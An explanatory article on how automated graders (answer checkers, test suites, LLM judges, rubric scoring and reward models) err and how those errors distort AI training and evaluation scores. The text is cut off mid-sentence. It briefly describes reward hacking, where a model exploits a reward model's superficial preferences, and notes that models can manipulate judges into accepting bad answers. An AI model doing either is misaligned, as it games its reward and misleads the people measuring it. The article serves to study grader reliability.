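# Reliability and bias of automated graders in AI training and evaluation

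## What are automated graders, and how do their scores train a model?

An AI model's score may stop rising because the model has stopped improving or because of the grader, the program that turns the model's outputs into scores. Developers use automated graders because they need far more grading than people can supply. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, still treats human experts as the gold standard, but describes them as slow and expensive. It advises teams to use automated graders where they can and to keep human grading mainly for checking those graders.

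### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an answer checker, which compares a final answer with a reference answer by fixed rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one to train its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it. An answer checker then extracts the answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference "under some notion of equivalence" (*Where the Verifier Fails*, 2026). The notion used can affect the score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of 1/2 and 0.5, which are equal, although a checker that matches strings of characters may treat them as different answers.

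A test suite grades code by running it. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), the model has to fix reported bugs from popular Python projects. A fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the tests that already worked. The suite doesn't compare the fix with a reference solution, so it accepts any code that passes the tests, including code with a bug that the tests don't cover.

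An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs. The task can be narrow. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct receives a question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and must reply "YES" or "NO". For the many questions with no single right answer, the judge usually uses a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, has a separate physician-written rubric for each.

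A learned reward model is also a neural network, but it has no written criteria. It learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and then outputs a single number for any answer. For R1, DeepSeek built 66,000 such pairs, using an earlier DeepSeek model to choose the better answer. That model judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, because judges can favour an answer for its place in the order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear margin. It also balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones.

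### Measuring and rewarding

A score from any of these graders can measure a model, for instance to compare it with last month's version, or serve as a reward, the number that training tries to increase. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service that the company is now winding down, describes the same string checks, Python programs and model judges for both purposes. A grading error makes the score wrong in either case, but it changes the model only when the score is used as a reward.

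Using the same grader for training and evaluation makes errors harder to see, because the model is then tested by the grader it has learned to suit. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini both to evaluate models on HealthBench questions and as one of the judges that trained them. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers regraded the same saved answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family. The ranking stayed similar, and the paper's proposed method came first under both graders. But the score of the model trained with GPT-4o as its judge fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, and that of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini fell from 33.9% to 30.8%, while a model trained with a DeepSeek judge lost less than one point. Some of the apparent gain from training with GPT judges probably came from the models learning what those judges favor.

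In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used one judge to supply the rewards and three others to measure the result. Those three were top-range models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that were too expensive to use in training. The researchers acknowledge that all the judges could still share some errors.

### How a rubric becomes a number

For each criterion in a HealthBench-style rubric, the judge decides whether the answer meets it. Positive weights belong to things a good answer does, negative weights to things it should not do. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

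$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. For example, an invented rubric for a question about chest pain has three criteria: the answer tells the user to call an ambulance (weight 5), asks how long the pain has lasted (weight 3), and names a diagnosis without enough evidence (weight −2). An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375. The best possible score is 1, and an answer that meets only the third criterion scores −0.25. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

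A single wrong verdict can change the score substantially. If the answer did include a question about the duration of the pain and the judge missed it, the score should have been (5 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.75, twice the reported score.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead divides by the sum of all the weights and phrases each pitfall positively ("avoids misinformation"), so that an answer earns credit for avoiding it. In the chest-pain example, the weights would be 5, 3 and 2, and the same answer would score 5/10 = 0.5. In the paper's experiments, giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10 worked better than adding up fixed weights. Rubric scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the formula is the same.

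### How scores train a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, and each output sampled from it is called a rollout. Most of the experiments on grader errors use the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and has since used for R1 and its later models.

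The algorithm needs a baseline, because a reward of 0.4 means little by itself: it may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to predict the reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$, which says how strongly and in which direction to adjust the model, is

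$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of that rollout, $\bar{r}$ the average reward in its group and $s$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question in the 2024 work and 16 for R1.

Suppose an answer checker accepts only one of four rollouts, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is about 0.433. The accepted rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and the other three get about −0.58 each. The update raises the probability of every token, or piece of text, in the accepted rollout and lowers it for the tokens in the others. To keep the process stable, the algorithm limits the size of each change, and many versions also penalize the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

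If the rewards for a prompt's rollouts are all 0 or all 1, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. These rewards can be correct when the question is far too hard or too easy for the policy, but a grader that rejects everything also gives all 0s.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with others for the same prompt. A grader that takes 0.2 off every rollout in a group therefore lowers the reported score but leaves the advantages unchanged. Harshness interferes with learning only if it changes the differences between rollouts' scores. A pass-or-fail grader easily does this, because a slightly stricter standard turns some passes into failures and leaves the other results unchanged. This is one reason OpenAI advises preferring smooth scores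 to pass-or-fail ones, since partial credit can separate two rollouts that would otherwise both get zero.

### False rejections and false acceptances

The true score is what an error-free grader would give, and the reported score is what the actual grader gives. A false rejection is a good output that the grader scores as bad, and a false acceptance is a bad output that it scores as good. Gupta and Joshi define the false rejection rate as the share of good outputs that the grader rejects, and the false acceptance rate as the share of bad outputs that it accepts.

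Measuring false rejections and false acceptances separately matters because they can offset each other in the total number of passes. For example, a grader might judge 100 outputs, of which 40 are good. If it rejects 10 of the good ones (a false rejection rate of 25%) and accepts 6 of the 60 bad ones (a false acceptance rate of 10%), it reports 36 passes. That total is close to the correct 40, even though 16 of the verdicts are wrong.

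Training depends on the grader's individual verdicts. If two of four rollouts are correct, the true rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If the grader wrongly rejects the second rollout, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, and that rollout's advantage falls from +1 to −0.58, the same as the two incorrect ones. The update then makes the correct answer less probable.

When a judge uses a rubric, it can make these errors on each criterion. The rubric can also be misspecified, meaning that its criteria do not measure the intended quality even when the judge applies them correctly. Whether a grade is an error also depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a true acceptance if only the answer matters, but a false acceptance if the reasoning is supposed to be sound.

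### From checkable answers to rubrics

Before reasoning models, developers mostly trained language models with reward models learned from human preferences. These reward models work for almost any kind of task, but they pick up superficial patterns from their data, such as favoring long answers, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them. In this failure, called reward hacking, the reward rises but the quality it should measure does not. For that reason, DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks and relied on answer checkers and test cases instead. It did use reward models for general requests, where no comparable checks were available, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

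Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on answers that can be checked, proved very effective in mathematics and programming. It is of little use for a medical consultation or a long explanation, where an answer can be partly right, complete but badly worded, or correct but dangerous. Gunjal and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, proposed using rubrics as rewards for such tasks, not just for evaluation. In their scheme, a checkable reward is a rubric with one criterion, "matches the correct answer".

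In one study, OpenAI models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and as many scientific ones, using a reference answer as a guide. GPT-4o-mini then graded 16 responses per prompt, and those scores were used to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The best version scored up to a relative 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric. That figure needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini was also the evaluator. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was only 7%, but it is more reassuring because the score depends on the option chosen and not on a judge's impression of the answer.

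The quality of the rubric also affected the results. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, training with rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by physicians and 32.0% for rubrics that a model wrote without the reference answer.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a complement to answer checkers even where a correct answer exists, since a checker cannot assess the quality of the reasoning. It also cites work in which combining the two kinds of reward beat using either alone. Rubrics have spread well beyond research prototypes. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four large Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the companies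 only partly document the practice.

DeepSeek has gone furthest in using a model as the grader. For V4, it kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, but dropped the reward models that output only a number for the rest. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself now grades rollouts on those harder-to-check tasks against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that the resulting scores are highly robust. Unlike an answer checker, this grader changes whenever the policy does.

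## What mistakes do graders make, and how often?

Researchers measure a grader's error rate by running it on outputs whose correct scores they already know and counting the wrong verdicts. The rates differ widely between kinds of grader. When answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject good answers, whereas LLM judges more often accept bad ones, though there are exceptions to both patterns.

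### Answer checkers

In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers, presumably because those answers take more varied forms.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Esther Xin looked for the causes of such rejections. She applied 43 fixed transformations, such as adding a full stop or changing the spacing, to 4,990 reference answers. Many of these transformations cannot change an answer's meaning, so a checker that rejects the result is certainly wrong, and nobody needs to adjudicate. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of the equivalent rewrites. The two lowest figures come from the same software library, Math-Verify, under two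 different settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers.

With the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, an expression could pass while the same expression followed by a full stop failed. The configuration that accepted 87.3% of equivalent answers never rejected one, but it failed to parse the rest and returned no verdict on them. If the training code turns a missing verdict into a zero, the policy receives the same reward as it would for a rejected answer.

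That configuration also accepted some wrong answers. It tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, which allows an answer to be off by one when the reference answer is at least 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was at or above that threshold and none when it was below, a pattern that the overall acceptance rate of 16.0% for such answers does not show. This error is systematic, meaning that it depends on a property of the task or output and so does not average out over many questions.

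Xin's transformations add stray full stops more often than models do, so her percentages don't measure how many points a model would lose on a benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones when it graded real model answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also cite another audit, in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

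Some developers compare checkers before they train a model. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one checker that lost the exponent when it parsed a boxed *a*². The Skywork team chose Math-Verify, but used its comparison only when the extracted answer and the reference differed as plain text. The team also found that parsing the reference answer could alter it unless they put it in a box first.

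The reference answer itself may be wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers collected model answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad training labels, and then found that 16.4% of them were correct.

### Test suites

Test suites tend to accept too many programs because they miss bugs that no test covers. When researchers gave HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, about 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, 15.3% of one set of programs passed the original tests but failed an extended suite. When people inspected such programs, only about half were wrong, so the extended suite had corrected some false acceptances but introduced false rejections.

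Adding tests automatically can make this worse. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote tests to repair coding tasks, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. Tests by human programmers can also be too narrow. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* mentions correct fixes that over-specific tests could reject. The likely reason, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, is that programmers wrote those tests to check one particular change.

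Even a test suite with no such defects measures only part of what a software project needs. In its *Research Update*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs. The researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. Only one of the four had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that the passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average.

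Four submissions is a small sample, and the model dates from early 2025. A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), found a smaller gap. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the contributions that pass the tests, even after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR adds that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

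Whether those passes are false acceptances depends on what the score is meant to measure. Many of them are probably correct if it measures whether the code does what the task asked, but they are a poor guide to how often an agent writes code that a project would use.

### LLM judges and reward models

Gupta and Joshi report that one LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. Both error rates were higher than the rule-based checker's, even though an LLM judge should at least be able to recognise a correct answer in an unusual format. If a model got half the questions right, this judge would give it a score of about 59%, and more than a quarter of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

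Error rates vary so much between judges that a single rate for "LLM judges" in general means little. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks. One of these, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers, each with a label showing which answer is objectively correct. Excluding ties, the judges' agreement with the labels ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guessing would give about 50%.

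Reward models can also be too strict. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that one, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. This may be partly due to the threshold the paper uses to convert the reward model's score to pass or fail, since a higher threshold rejects more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. The 2.0% figure could also be too low, because the wrong answers in this test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

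A grader's error rate on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, working without a reference answer, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. People and models can also manipulate judges into accepting bad answers, which tests on ordinary outputs do not measure.

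### Judges that apply rubrics

A judge using a rubric makes a separate decision on each criterion instead of one overall decision. Two benchmarks from 2026 test these decisions. The judge decides whether an output meets a single criterion, and the benchmark compares that verdict with a trusted label. Both benchmarks report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the percentage of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50%.

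*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 cases with human labels. Some cases concern research reports of about 7,100 tokens, and others concern the full record of a coding agent's work, which averages about 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every case independently, agreed on 90.4% of them and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

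*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers shorter tasks in which a model has to follow detailed instructions. Several language models agreed on the label for each of its 3,486 cases.

| Test set | Judges tested | Lowest balanced accuracy | Highest | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuVerBench, research reports | 18 | 51.6% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| RuVerBench, coding agents | 18 | 61.7% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
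| RubricEval, easy cases | 10 | 63.8% | 89.9% | – |
| RubricEval, hard cases | 12 | 55.7% | 84.8% | – |

On RuVerBench, the best judges are about as accurate as the human annotators, whose accuracy is probably slightly overstated because their own annotations helped determine the final labels. This is strong evidence that a good judge can apply a clear criterion. The weakest judge on both parts of the benchmark was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which researchers have also used to compare short answers with a reference. On research reports, it was barely more accurate than random guessing.

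RubricEval's lower figures need more caution. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which four judges agreed at the first pass. The hard cases are those on which the four still disagreed after a second look, so 55.7% is a judge's performance on disputed criteria, not a measure of its usual error rate. When two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gave the same verdict on a hard case, that verdict became the label. o3 was also the top scorer, although DeepSeek-R1 reached only 73.6%. People who checked 160 labels from the whole benchmark agreed with 85.0% of them, so some of a judge's correct verdicts may be marked wrong.

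Peng and colleagues also read the leading judges' mistakes and found two common patterns. In the first, the judge treats partial evidence as proof that the output met the whole criterion. For example, one criterion required an assistant not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The assistant correctly refused to reveal a secret key, but explained the hidden rule to the user in doing so. The judge passed the response because the key was safe.

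In the second pattern, the judge rejects good work because it adds requirements that the criterion does not contain, such as a specific wording. GPT-5.4 often did this on coding tasks, where it treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook a missing step. GPT-5.4 was lenient on research reports, so a judge's strictness may vary with the kind of task.

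### When criteria affect one another

A judge can check each criterion in a separate call or check the whole rubric in one call, which uses much less compute. The second method introduces an error called rubric interference, in which the other criteria in the list affect the verdict on a given criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests for it by changing the rest of the list while keeping the answer and the criterion fixed, so an ideal judge's verdict would stay the same. The changes are adding, removing, or reordering criteria, and inserting irrelevant ones from another conversation.

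On the medical benchmark HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it graded them alone or together with others. But all the verdicts stayed the same for only 36% of answers, since a single change is enough to exclude an answer. If each of ten verdicts had an 88.7% chance of staying the same, independently of the others, all ten would do so only about 30% of the time. Random variation cannot explain much of this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the identical evaluation.

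These tests measure consistency, and a judge could still be wrong when it grades a criterion alone. RubricEval measures accuracy. On a sample of its cases, GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% when it judged each criterion separately and 70.4% when it judged the whole list, with written reasoning in both cases. Peng and colleagues found that grouping criteria changed accuracy only slightly for research reports, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. For coding agents, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

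Separate calls also reduce the differences between judges' scores. When Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same responses from one model against whole lists of criteria at once, without reasoning, the scores ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate calls and reasoning, they ranged from 62% to 74%. This method requires one call for every criterion, which adds up to a large number of calls for a long rubric and thousands of rollouts.

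The interference study trains the judge to give the same analysis in a group as it gives alone, aiming for both accuracy and low cost. This training raised the share of answers with no changed verdict from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B on scientific questions. It made no difference for the larger Qwen3-32B on HealthBench.

### Biases known from human marking

Human graders are an imperfect standard. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade law exams, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script using the same model solution. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Marks also rise with the length of the answer and the legibility of the handwriting. A detailed rubric improves agreement, but some markers remain stricter than others. German courts will check whether an examiner made a false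 rejection by marking a defensible solution as wrong. Nagl found no study that tests automated graders of law exams on defensible alternative solutions.

Examiners call a marker's general strictness severity, and its opposite leniency. To measure it, they fit a statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, to the marks that several people gave the same work. Researchers now do the same with LLM judges. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which examines ratings of summaries on a five-point scale, the model is

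$$\frac{P(k+1)}{P(k)} = e^{\,q - h - d - t_k}$$

$P(k)$ is the probability that a rater gives a summary the rating $k$ on one dimension, such as fluency, so the left side is the odds of the next rating up. These odds rise with the summary's quality, $q$. They fall with the rater's severity, $h$, the difficulty of scoring well on that dimension, $d$, and the difficulty of that step on the scale, $t_k$. Since many raters score the same summaries, the model can separate a rater's severity from the quality of the summaries. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same idea to hate speech labels, where a severe rater has a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful.

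The largest differences in strictness come from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times each. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below it. The gap between these two judges is 2.72 units in the Rasch model, so the same essay has about 15 times better odds of getting the next higher mark from the lenient judge. Eleven of the 12 judges were stricter than the human reference, though little is known about the people who set the reference scores.

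Correlation with human scores would not have revealed this, because it stays the same when a judge takes an equal amount off every essay. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges. But such a deduction can change which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite.

Trained people differ much less than automated judges in how strictly they grade. On English essays that two people had each marked, their average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient of 11 automated judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the difference, but on a matched measure of spread, the automated judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

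All 11 judges were stricter than the human markers on those essays too. But language models are not always stricter than humans. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) compared three kinds of scorer on teachers' written answers and found that the LLM was the most lenient, followed by the human raters and then an older machine-learning model.

Some graders also keep their scores within a narrow range, giving weak work too much and strong work too little. Sunkavalli's judges at first seemed to do this, scoring the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of the effect is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that the marker overrated, so almost any second grader will score them lower.

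To remove the artefact, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. The bunching remained for all 11 judges in two of the four sets, disappeared in the third, and reversed in the fourth, a set of long narratives. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores cannot correct bunching, because the error changes with the quality of the work.

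In the related halo effect, an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities such as grammar and argument. It is unclear whether automated judges show this effect more than people do. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they do, but a closer comparison on the same essays found no good evidence for it. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the effect, and separate calls also helped with rubric interference.

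Earlier judges' well-known preference for long answers seems to have shrunk. For all 21 judges they tested, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the judge's choice and the difference in length between the two answers. However, they used only one prompt template and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and they warn against concluding that the problem is solved. The preference is also hard to test for. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that RewardBench, another benchmark for judges, tried to control for length by making the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, which reversed the link between length and quality instead of removing it.

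### Consistent and wrong

Some judges still favor answers in a particular position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a neutral judge should choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2 points, choosing one position about 69% of the time.

Yet Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge in the study. Its test–retest reliability, which measures how consistently a judge grades the same material when shown it again, was 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 but a position bias of 12.5 points. A judge can be both consistent and biased, since one that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time.

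A judge's verdicts can also be stable because it misses changes in substance. Chen and colleagues measured whether verdicts stay the same when only the surface of an answer changes, and whether they change when the substance does. The judges scored 0.945 on the first measure and 0.319 on the second. They usually noticed when a claim became broader, but largely missed it when a claim was stated with more certainty. In medicine, for instance, this could be a change from "may help" to "will help".

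Repeating an evaluation and taking a majority vote has limited value, because more votes cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Peng and colleagues found that accuracy improved up to about three to five votes, then stopped improving. Adding different judges may help more, although their errors tend to overlap. They can also share the same kind of bias, such as each favoring its own outputs.

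### Misapplied criteria and misspecified rubrics

All these tests of rubric judges measure whether a judge applies a criterion correctly, not whether the criterion was worth applying. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria in their source material because nobody could verify them reliably. One type required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date or a source. A judge with 95% accuracy on the remaining criteria could still produce misleading scores if the rubric is bad.

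*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of several AI agents working together. The study was meant to count the false statements that the agents asserted, but its judge had to flag any statement incompatible with the facts. The judge therefore counted it against an agent when the agent usefully reported a teammate's error. Three capable judges made the same mistake when the researchers scored them in the same way, so a better model would not have helped. The mistakes also did not cancel out when the study compared different set-ups, because some set-ups led to more such reports than others.

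Vague rubrics can also cause grading mistakes. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service answer that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days. A judge using a rubric for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give it a high score because it reads well. A criterion requiring the judge to compare each stated deadline with the policy would make this mistake much less likely, though the judge can fairly be blamed too, since the rubric does say "factual". Roy and colleagues therefore treat the judge and its rubric as a single measuring instrument, so the same model with two rubrics counts as two graders.

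Having careful people apply the criterion exactly as written can help show whether the judge or the criterion is at fault. If they disagree with the judge, the judge has misapplied the criterion, and a stronger model, separate calls or written reasoning may help. In RubricEval, reasoning alone added 6.7 to 8.4 points of balanced accuracy when judges graded one criterion at a time. If the people agree with the judge but the designer still thinks the verdict is wrong, the criterion has to change. If the people disagree with one another, the criterion is probably too vague.

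Agreement between judges is no substitute for checking a rubric against people's preferences. Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing general-purpose rubrics, and the method that led to the most agreement between judges was not the best at predicting which answers people preferred. They repair rubrics by splitting a criterion that covers two things, replacing an abstract quality with something observable, stating when a criterion applies, or capping the score if an answer has a serious fault. They also drop criteria that do not favour the answers people prefer. For example, the answers in many pairs differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only about half the time. Selecting criteria in this way raised the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with people from 65.0% to 68.6%.

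## How can a faulty grader make an improving model look stuck?

A grader's errors can keep a score flat in two ways. In an apparent plateau, the model improves but its reported score hardly moves. In a training stall, the model itself stops improving because the reward no longer separates its better outputs from its worse ones. One faulty grader can cause both problems. Regrading saved outputs with a better grader is enough to reveal the progress hidden by an apparent plateau, but a stalled model needs more training with a better reward.

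### How errors flatten the curve

Let *t* be the true success rate, the share of a model's outputs that are good. If a pass-or-fail grader has a false rejection rate of *r* and a false acceptance rate of *a*, the share of outputs that it passes is

$$\text{reported rate} = (1-r)\,t + a\,(1-t) = a + (1-a-r)\,t$$

Epidemiologists use the same relation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

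The factor J = 1 − *a* − *r*, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the share of a true gain that shows up in the reported score. If J is 0.5, a 20-point improvement raises the reported score by only 10 points. If J is 0, the grader accepts good and bad outputs equally often, so the score stays at *a* however much the model improves. If J is negative, the score falls as the model improves.

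False acceptances shrink the measured improvement as much as false rejections do. The error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500 give a J of about 0.50 for the LLM judge and about 0.90 for the rule-based checker. If a model's true accuracy rose from 40% to 60%, the judge's scores would be higher than the checker's but would show only half of the gain, rising from 54% to 64%, while the checker's would rise from 36% to 54%.

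The same grader can also overstate a weak model's score and understate a strong one's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. By the formula, the reported score is too high when the model's true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

Random variation can then hide the remaining gain. On a test of 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. With a J of 0.2, a true gain of 20 points becomes a reported gain of 4, which is easy to mistake for chance. The test would need about 25 times as many questions (1/J²) to detect the gain as reliably as it would with a perfect grader.

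All this assumes that *a* and *r* stay constant. If they change during training, the reported score can stay flat even when J is high. Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer, and the model's true accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while the false rejection rate rises from 10% to 25%. The reported score is 45% before and after. This could happen in practice, since *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) cites a study in which rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, whose correct answers took more varied forms. Comparisons between models have the same weakness. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if J differs between two models, correcting both scores with the same error rates can put the worse model ahead.

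### Ten criteria, all or nothing

Small error rates on single criteria compound when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. For example, a judge might wrongly reject each met criterion 15% of the time and never accept an unmet one. If its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes a ten-criterion rubric with a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The rubric as a whole then has a false rejection rate of 80% and a J of 0.2.

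If the model meets each criterion independently with probability *p*, the true pass rate is *p*¹⁰ and the reported one is (0.85*p*)¹⁰.

| Success on each criterion | True pass rate | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2% |
| 85% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 35% | 7% |
| 95% | 60% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

A model that improves from 80% to 95% on each criterion goes from failing most tasks to passing most of them, but its reported score rises only from 2% to 12%. The early progress is very hard to detect, since improving from 80% to 85% would raise the expected number of passes on a 100-prompt test only from two to four. A model that had become perfect would appear stuck at 20%.

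Allowing for false acceptances changes little. If the judge also passed 10% of unmet criteria, the reported score would go from 3% to 13%. The assumption that errors are independent matters more. If the judge's errors were concentrated in the same answers, for instance because it rejected every criterion when an answer had an unusual layout, more of the perfect answers would pass, up to a maximum of 85%.

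The all-or-nothing rule causes most of the problem. If the score were the average share of criteria met, a true rise from 80% to 95% would appear as a rise from 68% to 81% with the same judge, so 85% of the improvement would still be visible. A more accurate judge would also help. A perfect answer would pass 60% of the time with a false rejection rate of 5% on each criterion, and 90% of the time with a rate of 1%.

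### How the reward stops teaching

A training stall begins when too many groups of rollouts have zero variance, meaning that all their rewards are the same, since GRPO learns nothing from such groups. For a prompt on which the grader accepts each rollout independently with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts has zero variance with probability

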